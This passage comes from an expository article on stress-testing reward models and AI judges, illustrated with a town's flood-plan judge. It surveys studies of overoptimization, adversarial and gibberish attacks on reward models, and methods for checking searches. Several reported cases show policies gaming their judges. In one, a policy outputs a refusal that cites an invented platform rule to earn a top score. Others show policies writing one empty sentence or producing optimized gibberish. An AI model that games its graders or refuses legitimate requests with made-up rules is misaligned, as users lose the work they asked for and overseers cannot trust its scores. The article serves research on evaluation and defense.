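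Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results of a later experiment up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails close to the origin, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the judge's own score, which is another reason to collect gold-standard labels rather than infer the peak from the judge's scores.

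Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold-standard scores at almost the same KL, and the gap between the judge's score and the gold standard was also nearly the same for both. If this holds in general, the town could test the judge with a small planner, which takes less compute, before using a large one. But the comparison covers only two sizes, both from the GPT-3 family.

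### What later work changed

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* adds the amount of preference data, for which the 2022 study found no clean formula. In it, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) assume that the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The judge learns from M comparisons, and a fraction p of all answers are relevant to any given prompt. They prove that no policy within K nats of the original can gain more than

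$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The K term is the earlier √(2K) limit for normally distributed errors, applied here to true quality. The other term is a limit set by the judge's data. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the judge has no data on any others. The best of m draws from a normal distribution averages at most √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean.

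Extra data therefore raises the data limit very slowly. Increasing pM from 1,000 to 1,000,000 raises it by only 38%. Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), more search can't raise the limit on quality, and it may do harm.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data limit with a 70-billion-parameter gold standard and judges of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They ran best-of-n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded each judge's peak. For the smallest judge, the predicted formula, √log M, explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M, which grows slightly faster than the predicted formula, fit almost as well, explaining 99.0%. For the two larger judges, the predicted formula fit significantly better when the labels had no noise. The peak still grew slowly when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

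The theory treats the quality of each answer as unrelated to that of similar answers, and it uses p alone to represent a real judge's ability to generalize. Nobody knows p for flood plans, so the town can't calculate the right amount of search. It has to find the peak by experiment and should repeat the test after retraining the judge. The experiments didn't include reinforcement learning. Their second search method only reweighted the same 8,192 answers per prompt, so it couldn't produce any text the original policy hadn't written.

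Overoptimization also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula still describes the results, with GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold standard. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fit about equally well, so the rise and fall in win rate is better established than the exact formula.

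A best-of-n comparison in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) shows why a tester can't rank judges by the scores they give the answers they pick. Three reward models each chose from up to 405 answers per prompt, across 1,000 prompts. The standard Bradley–Terry model scored its picks higher than the other two scored theirs, but the gold standard scored the Bradley–Terry picks lowest.

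### Reinforcement learning against the judge

When the planner itself is trained, the tester should save regular checkpoints and have the panel read a sample from each. Some training methods periodically reset the reference point of the KL penalty to the current planner. The penalty then measures only the distance since the last reset, so the tester has to compute the KL from the original planner separately.

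*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes a small LLM judge that failed during ordinary training, without anyone trying to attack it. The judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that graded answers to school mathematics problems from 1 to 5 and received the correct answer alongside each response. The table shows how many test problems the trained policies solved.

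| Training | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| LLM judge, no penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| LLM judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| LLM judge, gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Rule that checks the answer, no penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% |

Training against the judge without a penalty destroyed nearly all of the larger policy's ability to solve the problems. The same kind of training worked well when a simple rule checked the answers, so the judge caused the failure. Ackermann and colleagues saw policies add excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags, which raised the judge's score even though the judge had the correct answer for comparison.

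The smaller policy shows why the tester needs checkpoints. Its accuracy peaked early, then fell while the judge's score rose sharply. The policy still ended far above its starting accuracy, so a tester who compared only the start and end would have counted the run as a success.

Gradient regularization discourages the policy from settling where a small change in its parameters would change the score sharply. In these runs, the gradient grew when the policy began to exploit the judge, so its size is a useful warning sign that doesn't require a panel to measure. It can't replace the panel, because a judge might overrate a broad region of outputs, where the gradient would stay small.

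It is also unclear how much a KL penalty adds beyond stopping the search early. In the 2022 experiments, the gold-standard score depended only on the KL the policy had reached, so a penalty had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warned that other training settings might change this. Ackermann and colleagues did find a difference on general chat prompts. Even though they stopped each run early, based on its win rate during training, the 1.5B policy beat reference answers 27.6% of the time with a penalty and 21.7% without. The tester should therefore run the search with the exact settings the town plans to use, then repeat it without the penalty to measure the penalty's effect.

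### Three levels of pressure on process reward models

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, not only the final answer. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested such models for mathematics at three levels: edited solutions, a search for added words that raise the score, and reinforcement learning. The models were two versions of Skywork's process reward model, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and one from Qwen with 7 billion. Only the Qwen model went through all three.

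Rewording a solution or changing its length while preserving its meaning moved most scores by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Edits that broke the reasoning had uneven effects. Inserting an unfounded assumption lowered the Qwen model's score by 0.78 on average but the larger Skywork model's by only 0.15.

For the word search, Tiwari and colleagues took flawed solutions to problems from AIME, a difficult American high-school contest, and looked for up to 100 tokens that would raise the judge's score when added. They used the judge's parameters to guide the search, then tested the tokens they found on flawed solutions to the following year's problems.

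| Judge | Score on new flawed solutions | With the 100 tokens found |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The search used only eight solutions for training and eight for testing, so the small differences mean little. But the smallest judge clearly failed, and the Qwen model seemed robust.

Reinforcement learning contradicted that impression. The policy trained against the Qwen model reached a perfect score within 100 training steps, while its accuracy fell to zero. For every problem it wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step". The judge had learned to find the first wrong step, and that sentence contains none.

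The word search couldn't have found this exploit because it had to keep the flawed solution. The Qwen model's overall score is the score of the worst step, so adding words could do little while the bad step remained. The policy could leave out every step, including the bad one.

The policy trained against the smaller Skywork model kept writing mathematics. Its score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but it never solved more than about 4% of the problems. To find out what the judge was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so 43% of the gain came from style. They attribute the rest to content, but with accuracy this low, most of that content can't have been correct mathematics.

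These problems were probably too hard for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. A useful control would be to train the same policy with a rule that checks the answers, as in the school mathematics experiment. If accuracy stayed near zero with that rule too, the low accuracy would be weak evidence against the judge, but the judge's high scores for wrong solutions would still count against it.

### Attackers that look for disagreement

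A planner trained on the judge's score can raise it by writing better plans. An attacker has to find bad plans that score well, but the panel can't read every attempt during training. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a second reward model in place of such a panel. Its method, Adv-RM, rewards the attacker for answers that the target model scores above a typical answer but the second model scores very low.

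Two models trained on similar preferences should agree about ordinary answers, so when one scores an answer high and the other scores it very low, the high score is suspect. Bukharin and colleagues checked this with a gold-standard reward model. On ordinary answers, disagreement was almost unrelated to quality (a correlation of −0.05). On the attacker's answers, where disagreement was much greater, the correlation was −0.70. Disagreement is therefore a good sign that an answer is overrated only when it is strong.

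They attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. An attack succeeded if the target preferred the attacker's answer to another answer but an outside judge preferred the other one. The table gives the success rates according to human annotators, who saw 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced them.

| Target | Synonym swaps | Prolonged ordinary training | Adv-RM |
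|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 18% | 79% |

The largest model was not much more resistant to attack than the others, and each model had a different weakness. The 27B model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, the 70B model to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the 340B model to answers without punctuation. Attacks found against one Nemotron model didn't work on the other, so a tester can't rely on attacks built for a different judge.

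The measured success rate also depended on the outside judge. Against the 70B model, it was 83% according to humans, 71% according to DeepSeek-R1 and 24% according to Llama 405B. Some of the answers that misled the target may also have misled the two language models.

Adv-RM can't find an output that both reward models overrate. The plan judge and a second judge could easily overrate the same plan if the town trained both on the same panel's verdicts and the panel favored confident prose. Giving the second judge different training data or a different base model would reduce the overlap in their errors. Separately, Bukharin and colleagues used the attacker's answers to train new reward models.

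### Optimized gibberish

Adv-RM's attacker is limited to writing natural language. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) removed that limit by adding a fixed step that scrambled the attacker's words into meaningless text before they reached the judge. The attacker was trained by reinforcement learning, using only the judge's scores and without access to the judge's parameters.

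Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the standard test for reward models. They used 100 prompts, each with one reference answer from GPT-5, and sampled eight outputs per prompt from each attack.

| Text | Average score | Share above the GPT-5 answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reference answers | +17.48 | |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
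| Scrambled output before training | −18.15 | 1.1% |
| Optimized gibberish, one scrambling method | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| Optimized gibberish, another method | +43.78 | 100% |

With the stronger method, all 800 outputs scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the attacker produced repeated programming terms mixed with fragments of several languages. The judge gave this 43.75 points and the GPT-5 story 30.63. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average gap of 26 points corresponds to odds of about 260 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish.

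None of the random token strings beat the reference answer, so the judge does not give high scores to everything unfamiliar. The scrambled output scored even lower on average before training. A tester who tried only random nonsense would have concluded that the judge handles nonsense correctly, which is true for nearly all nonsense. The strings it overrates are rare, and the attacker found them by optimizing for the judge's score.

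Zhang and colleagues got similar results against a second reward model, built on Qwen. Reference answers averaged +8.12 and random tokens −7.94, while the two kinds of optimized gibberish averaged +16.86 and +14.81, scoring higher than the reference answer in 97.9% and 92.9% of cases, respectively. The weakness is therefore not limited to one base model, though both reward models come from the same developer's series.

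A test on short excerpts would have missed one of the attacks. Zhang and colleagues found that outputs from the weaker method against the main target scored above +30 on average at the full 2,048 tokens, but about +7 when cut to 1,792. The tester should therefore score texts at the full length that the planner can write.

This search had more freedom than most planners have, because it had no KL penalty and didn't have to produce readable text. It shows that the top-ranked judge badly overrates some inputs and that a search using only the scores can find them. Whether an ordinary planner would ever find such inputs depends on how the town uses the judge.

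### How much a failed search is worth

When a search succeeds, the panel can read the overrated plan and confirm that the judge has a serious fault. But a failed search may mean that the judge has no serious faults, or that the search was too weak to find them.

In synthetic experiments, Bukharin and colleagues tested the same kind of judge with three searches and got very different results. They counted a strict success when the judge scored an answer above average but the gold standard scored it far below average. On test prompts, synonym swaps succeeded 0% of the time, prolonged ordinary training 1.3% and Adv-RM 100%. A tester who had stopped after the ordinary training would have called the judge robust.

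The tester can check the strength of a search by planting a flaw. For example, the town could fine-tune a copy of the plan judge to overrate any plan that mentions an invented consulting firm, then run the same search against the copy. If the search doesn't find the firm's name, its failure to find a flaw in the real judge is very weak evidence that there is none. If it finds the planted flaw in nine runs out of ten but finds nothing in the real judge, the real judge probably has no flaw that is equally easy to find. Harder flaws may remain, so it is worth planting several, including some that depend on a combination of features.

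It also helps to check whether the search raised the judge's score. In the word search against the Qwen process reward model, the flawed solutions used for training scored 0.66 before the search and 0.44 with the best 100 tokens it found. A search that ends with a lower score than it started with has failed as an optimizer, so its result shouldn't count as evidence of robustness. The tester should then try a different kind of search, preferably one that can change parts of the text that the first could not.

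Best-of-n is an exception, because its results support a statistical conclusion even when it finds no overrated plans. If the panel reads the winners for 300 briefs at best-of-100 and finds none overrated, the error rate for similar briefs, with the same planner and the same n, is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The tester still has to check smaller values of n, since a moderately overrated plan can win among 16 drafts and lose among 100. This calculation doesn't work for a trained attacker, because the next attacker isn't a random draw from the same source as the last one and may try kinds of plans that the last one didn't.

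## How to tell whether a high-scoring output is really bad

A search test finds plans that the judge scores highly, and someone then has to decide which of them deserve their scores. So far, we have used the panel as the gold standard and assumed that it is right. In practice, the gold standard is often another language model, and people make mistakes too. A search can produce plans that mislead both the judge and the gold standard, even if it never uses the gold standard's scores. Quality then seems to rise with the judge's score, so the judge appears to pass the test.

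### A search that misled its own gold standard

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a stronger model instead of humans as the gold standard. That model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9. They used these scores to train Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then trained three small policies against the judges for up to 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning.

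Some of the judges gave a score immediately, while the reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning first. Most of the reasoning judges learned to do this by imitating the gold standard's written reasoning (distillation), and reinforcement learning then refined their scores.

The non-reasoning judges failed in the usual way, with most policies eventually getting the top score of 9 from the judge while their gold-standard score fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it at any of the four strengths tried with the 14B judge.

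Policies trained against the distilled 4B and 8B reasoning judges kept improving according to both the judge and the gold standard. The gold-standard score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. A tester who looked only at the two scores would have called these judges robust.

The researchers then read 100 outputs from the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B and found the same strategy in all of them. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. The policy produced a refusal, which stated that platform rules didn't allow it to write essays. It then added a line marking the end of the response, a note praising the refusal, and the text of an invented rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. gpt-oss-120b gave this 9 out of 9. The instructions to the gold standard already said to mark down answers crafted to get a high score. The researchers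 rewrote the instructions to target this particular trick, but it still worked.

It also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. In the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, so a score of 50% means a tie. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5, but only 39.1% on a set of harder prompts with a stronger baseline. Another Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% and 86.2% respectively. These results don't show that every judge is vulnerable, since GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b come from the same developer, and policies built on the other two base models did less well on the benchmark.

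Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge is much more effective for training when it has access to the gold standard's reasoning. But the judge's imitation of the gold standard may also explain why the gold standard didn't detect the trick. A distilled judge probably learns the gold standard's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so an output that exploits one of these weaknesses fools both. The non-reasoning judges had more faults of their own, which the gold standard could detect. If this is right, a gold standard is less useful for finding faults in a judge that closely imitates it.

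If the town trains the plan judge on a large model's verdicts, it should therefore not use the same model to mark the search test. Whatever standard it uses, people should read some of the winning plans at every checkpoint, especially after a sudden jump in the gold-standard score. A trick that appears in every plan is obvious after a few, but people would need to read 59 plans to have a 95% chance of seeing a trick that appears in 5% of them.

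### Agreement on ordinary outputs

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how well the judges agreed with the gold standard on 738 ordinary examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, scaled here so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Gold-standard score of policies late in training |
|---|---|---|
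| 4B reasoning, distilled | 85.94 | High |
| 4B reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.10 | Low |
| 8B reasoning, distilled | 89.34 | High |
| 8B reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.99 | Low |
| 14B non-reasoning | 87.82 | Low |
| 14B non-reasoning, with scoring guides from the gold standard | 89.72 | Low |

The two 4B judges differ in agreement by less than a point, which could easily be chance, yet the gold standard's ratings of their policies went in opposite directions. The judge with the highest agreement was one of those that policies exploited in the usual way. So agreement on ordinary answers didn't predict how the gold standard would rate the trained policies, let alone whether those policies were any good.

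*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares safety judges with human raters. These judges decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, and researchers use them to count how often attacks on chatbots succeed. Earlier studies had found that such judges agreed closely with human raters on ordinary outputs. For this paper, people labeled outputs from five attacks on four chatbots.

Two of the audit's figures need correcting. It gives the number of labels as 6,642 in most places and 6,442 in one, but its two batches, of 2,370 and 4,272, add up to 6,642. It also describes 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The percentages must have been swapped, because 1,437 is about 22% of 6,642.

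StrongREJECT, an automatic judge, had flagged all of these outputs as harmful, so people disagreed with it on nearly four in five. The audit then tested four other safety judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, and they did only slightly better than guessing. When one of them, JailJudge, rated outputs from Llama-3.1-8B, it had a 48% to 64% chance of scoring a random harmful output above a random harmless one, depending on the attack.

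These judges would do better in ordinary use, because the audit left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. Optimization doesn't explain all the errors either, since some of the hardest outputs to judge for one chatbot came from repeating the harmful request until something got through. But the outputs a tester has left after a search are selected in a similar way, because some judge scored each of them highly. In one of the audit's comparisons, a best-of-n attack had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

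### Four possible standards

| Standard | Main advantage | How a search can defeat it | Possible use with the plan judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Closest to what the judge should predict | Persuasive plans with faults that are hard to spot | The panel reads winning plans without seeing their scores |
| A stronger judge | Can read thousands of plans | Faults it shares with the judge | Sorts plans for the panel to read |
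| Several unlike judges | Catches faults peculiar to one model | Faults they all share | Disagreement sends a plan to the panel |
| Verifiable tasks | A persuasive answer can't change the result | Faults in the parts that nobody can check | An engineer recalculates costs and water levels |

Human labels, the obvious choice for testing a judge of human approval, can also become less accurate when the model is trained with RLHF. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared people's verdicts on a model's answers with known results before and after training. Their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on question answering, which is worse than chance, and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming. People approved of more answers after training, although the answers weren't necessarily more correct.

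The town can check for this by planting errors, such as a wrong cost or a misplaced wall, in some of the winning plans and counting how many the panel misses. Planting them only in ordinary plans would make the test too easy, because the search may have made the winning plans more persuasive.

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on questions about what follows from a short text, taking the majority of 100 human annotators as correct. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth about

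$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

independent judges. With φ = 0.391, nine judges are worth only 2.2, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, when independent judges would almost never have been wrong. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges were worth about 3.5. Both studies used ordinary items, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges also sometimes agreed almost unanimously on wrong verdicts about attack outputs.

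Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the effect of optimizing against a judge on tasks with verifiable answers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on those judgments. A separate check, not used in training, compared its final answers with the known solutions. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), in which a weaker model supplies the reward, also keeps an answer checker out of training.

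Suppose a share a of the answers are correct, and the judge accepts a share t of the correct answers and f of the wrong ones. The share it accepts is then

$$p = at + (1-a)f.$$

Since t and f can't exceed 1, the gap p − a can be at most 1 − a. Here it was 0.74, close to the maximum of 0.8. It could be that large only because Zhou had kept the model from writing out its working, which made most of its answers wrong. When the model wrote out its working and got most problems right, the gap was about 0.1.

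The formula also shows why a tester can't correct for a standard's errors using an error rate measured before the search. The judge accepted 96% of correct answers throughout, but the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%. A tester who saw it accept 94% of answers after the search, and assumed it still accepted 65% of the wrong ones, would calculate that more than 90% were correct, when the true figure was still 20%.

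Zhou also tested judges from other model families on these answers. A panel of three that accepted an answer only if all three approved was stricter than the original judge, but the share of wrong answers it accepted still rose from 44% before training to 55% after. The three judges seem to respond to the same signs of plausibility, so training that makes an answer more plausible to one tends to make it more plausible to the others.

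Making the judge give its own answer before it used the one it was judging worked much better. The judge accepted 72% of wrong answers when it was only told to recalculate, but 1.2% when it had to commit to an answer first and could accept only a match. A judge that works this way accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself.

Most flood plans have no single right answer. But the plan judge could estimate the peak water level or the cost of a wall before reading the plan's figure, and an engineer could check both. The panel might still reject a plan with sound figures, so these checks can catch some bad plans but can't replace the panel.

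### When nobody knows the right answer

Suppose a plan would let an automated system control the town's flood gates for the next 50 years and decide each night which fields and streets to flood. The panel can vote on the plan today, but nobody has lived under such a system, and the panel members' views on reflection may depend on facts that nobody has yet. A stronger judge or a group of judges can't supply those facts. An engineer can check the gates, but not whether people would approve of handing over the decision.

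Testers can still look for contradictions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes how to do this when a right answer exists but is hard to find. The tester picks inputs whose right answers must be related in a known way, even if the answers themselves are unknown. As in the flip tests, answers that break this relation can't all be right.

For the flood gates, the tester could check that:

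- the plan gets the same score whether the council or a resident describes it;
- a judge that prefers plan A to plan B, and B to C, also prefers A to C;
- a version that floods one more home, with no benefit to anyone, gets a lower score.

In the last check, the tester knows which version is worse without knowing whether either is acceptable. But as with flip rates, passing the check doesn't put an upper limit on the judge's errors.

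In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) found that training could improve consistency without improving moral judgment. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and had a small Gemma model write eight competing arguments about each, from an assigned ethical standpoint. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs, and its verdicts served as the reward. The researchers tested the model on other moral questions before and after training.

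| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that flip when the options change places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Siding with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepting the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Choosing the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The first row shows a clear improvement in consistency, but none of the other rows shows one in judgment. The model was almost as likely as before to side with the narrator, whichever party told the story. It also did slightly worse on the fables, by 1.5 to 4.8 points (95% interval).

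Consistency can also improve without training. With four arbitrary worked examples in the prompt, the original model's flip rate fell to 4.3%, but the model accepted the user's framing in 81.4% of cases.

The evidence comes from one small model, with one run of each training method, although two variants of the training gave the same overall pattern. The share of replies rated as accepting the user's framing depends heavily on which model scores them. Before training, it was 5.2% when the model scored its own replies and 54.3% when a larger Gemma model scored them, though it rose after training under both scorers. The training rewarded good arguments rather than consistency, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if someone optimized directly for a consistency test.

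The improvement was also limited to one role. When the trained model judged human-written arguments, changing their order flipped its verdict 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9% before training. To find out whether the plan judge is consistent, the town has to test it on judging plans.

The second row of the table is a consistency test. A model that sides with whichever party tells the story contradicts itself, and a tester can see this without knowing who was right in the quarrel. A tester who changed only the order of the options would have seen a large improvement and missed this problem, which training had barely reduced. It therefore makes sense to use several kinds of check and to keep some out of both training and model selection.

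We can find out that a consistent judge has the wrong priorities only by comparing its verdicts with people's, as in the medical study by Chandak and colleagues. But the panel's first verdict on the flood gates may not last. The town could brief the panel again a month later and ask for a second verdict. If a third of the members change their minds, a judge's agreement with the first vote doesn't show that it can predict what they would approve of on reflection.

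## Whether one kind of robustness predicts or produces the other in judges

To test the plan judge by search, the town needs thousands of drafts or a training run, plus a panel to read the winners. A natural test needs only a fixed set of plans, which the town can reuse for every judge it considers. The town could save a lot of work if judges that pass natural tests also tended to withstand search, or if training a judge to pass them made it harder to exploit. The evidence from image classifiers is mixed, because training them against attacks improved some kinds of natural robustness and worsened others.

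Most of the evidence on prediction concerns accuracy on a fixed test set, so it helps to know what accuracy alone should tell us.

### What accuracy predicts when errors are only noise

In the simplest case, a judge's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, solve this case numerically, but it also has a short exact answer. Let $\sigma_V$ be the standard deviation of true quality and $\sigma_X$ that of the noise. The judge's accuracy on random pairs of drafts is

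$$A = 1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sigma_X}{\sigma_V},$$

and best-of-n with this judge achieves a share

$$\frac{\sigma_V}{\sqrt{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}} = \cos\big(\pi(1-A)\big)$$

of the gain that selection by true quality would achieve. A judge with 70% accuracy gets 59% of the possible gain, one with 80% gets 81%, and one with 90% gets 95%.

The share is the same for every n, so a tester who knew the accuracy would learn nothing more from a search. But the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured shows that judges' errors aren't always this simple, and a tester may not be able to tell how the errors are structured from accuracy on ordinary pairs.

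### Ten reward models with different amounts of label noise

To see how far trained reward models depart from this case, Wen and colleagues trained ten of them from one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reversing a different share of the labels in each training set. Each model served as the gold standard for the other nine, giving 90 pairs of a judge and a gold standard. For each pair, they optimized one policy against the judge and another in the same way against the gold standard, then divided the first policy's gain in gold-standard score by the second's. If a search with the panel's own verdicts raised approval by 10 points and a search with the plan judge raised it by 6, this ratio would be 0.6. A negative ratio would mean that optimizing against the judge lowered the gold-standard score.

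Accuracy on RewardBench predicted the ratio fairly well for best-of-n, with a Spearman correlation (a correlation between rankings) of 0.75. The correlation was 0.61 for reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Judges with about the same accuracy still had quite different outcomes.

Accuracy is a useful guide for a town choosing a judge, but the most accurate judge is often not the best one. Wen and colleagues ranked the policies by outcome and averaged the reciprocal of the rank of the policy that the most accurate judge produced. The average was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for reinforcement learning. It would be 0.5 if the most accurate judge always produced the second-best policy, and about 0.31 if the judge were chosen at random from nine.

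The ten models differ less than the judges a town could choose from, because reversing labels at random makes a judge noisier but doesn't make one judge score long answers higher and another score confident prose higher. Even so, they behaved differently under search. Quality hardly fell as best-of-n selection got stronger when the gold standard was the model trained on unaltered labels. When it was a model trained on 15% reversed labels, quality fell noticeably for nearly all the judges, including some about as accurate as those in the first case.

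Wen and colleagues also measured accuracy and outcome separately for five kinds of prompt: easy chat, hard chat, code, mathematics and safety. The table shows the average of their 25 correlations for each search method.

| Accuracy measured on | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| The same kind of prompt as the search | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| A different kind of prompt | 0.52 | 0.38 |

For best-of-n, accuracy predicts the outcome better when it is measured in the same domain, especially for mathematics. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics, while accuracy on the other kinds of prompt correlated at only 0.24 to 0.34. For reinforcement learning, matching the domain barely improved prediction, possibly because a policy trained on all five kinds at once carries behavior learned on one kind over to the others.

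They then had GPT-4o reword a growing share of the test prompts, leaving the search prompts unchanged. The correlation between test accuracy and the reinforcement-learning outcome weakened steadily, while the best-of-n correlation changed less. If accuracy on reworded prompts predicted robustness to search better than ordinary accuracy does, the correlation should have risen. This is only weak evidence against such a link, because rewording also made the test prompts less like the search prompts.

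The choice of answers in the test set also mattered. For best-of-n, the most predictive test pairs consisted of an average answer and a poor one. For reinforcement learning, they consisted of a very good answer and an average one, probably because training moves the policy toward answers that rank high under the gold standard. To predict how the plan judge will do in training, the town should include pairs that set an excellent plan against a decent one.

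A judge's calibration, which measures whether its confidence matches its accuracy, barely predicted the outcome, with a correlation of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for reinforcement learning. This makes sense for best-of-n, because doubling every score changes the judge's confidence but not which response scores highest.

### A strong link at best-of-16

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested many more judges, 113 reward models in all. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and in most domains the judge must pick the one correct answer out of four. Each model also chose among 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. Across the models, the average RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of the chosen answers had a Pearson correlation of 0.87.

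This is higher than the correlation Wen and colleagues found, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 113 models cover a wide range of ability, which makes any correlation easier to see. The search was also weak, at 1.8 nats, and most of the seven benchmarks have answers that a program can check. The result supports using a fixed test to choose a judge for best-of-16, but we can't extend it to best-of-10,000.

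Results were less simple for reinforcement learning, where Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models with a KL penalty. The benchmark roughly identified the worst judges, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies. However, they report each policy's best checkpoint from runs with various settings, which shows how good a policy can get before its quality declines. Policies trained against two judges could reach the same peak even if only one collapsed soon afterwards, so the similar results don't show that the judges are equally robust.

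Some high-scoring judges did much worse than others with the same score when used to train a policy. Performance dropped significantly when the judge and the policy came from different lines of models, and also when the judge's training prompts differed from those used to train the policy. The different lines can be closely related, as with a judge built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a policy from the Tulu 3 family, which both descend from the same base model.

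The mismatch in prompts is a natural shift, which here occurred together with a search. The two did more damage than one would expect from the benchmark score. Best-of-16 results stayed in line with the benchmark, so the damage may appear only under stronger search. This is another reason to test the plan judge with the planner and briefs that the town will use.

### Equal accuracy and opposite results

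*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of what accuracy can miss. It compared two LLM judges that explain their verdicts, then trained a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter policy against each.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Policy trained against the judge | Improved | Collapsed |

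The judges' scores rose steadily in both runs. Liu and colleagues found a similar mismatch, in that agreement on ordinary answers did not predict the trained policies' gold-standard ratings.

Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the judges' explanations. A judge may correctly prefer a kind reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but give the reply's bullet points as the reason. They call this spurious correctness. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B's reasons didn't match the reference reasons in 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The gap was similar or larger on the other two benchmarks.

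The fidelity score is the share of all items on which the judge gives the right verdict for a matching reason. Across seven judges, ordinary accuracy correlated at 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained policy's average performance, depending on the benchmark. The fidelity score correlated at 0.92 to 0.96.

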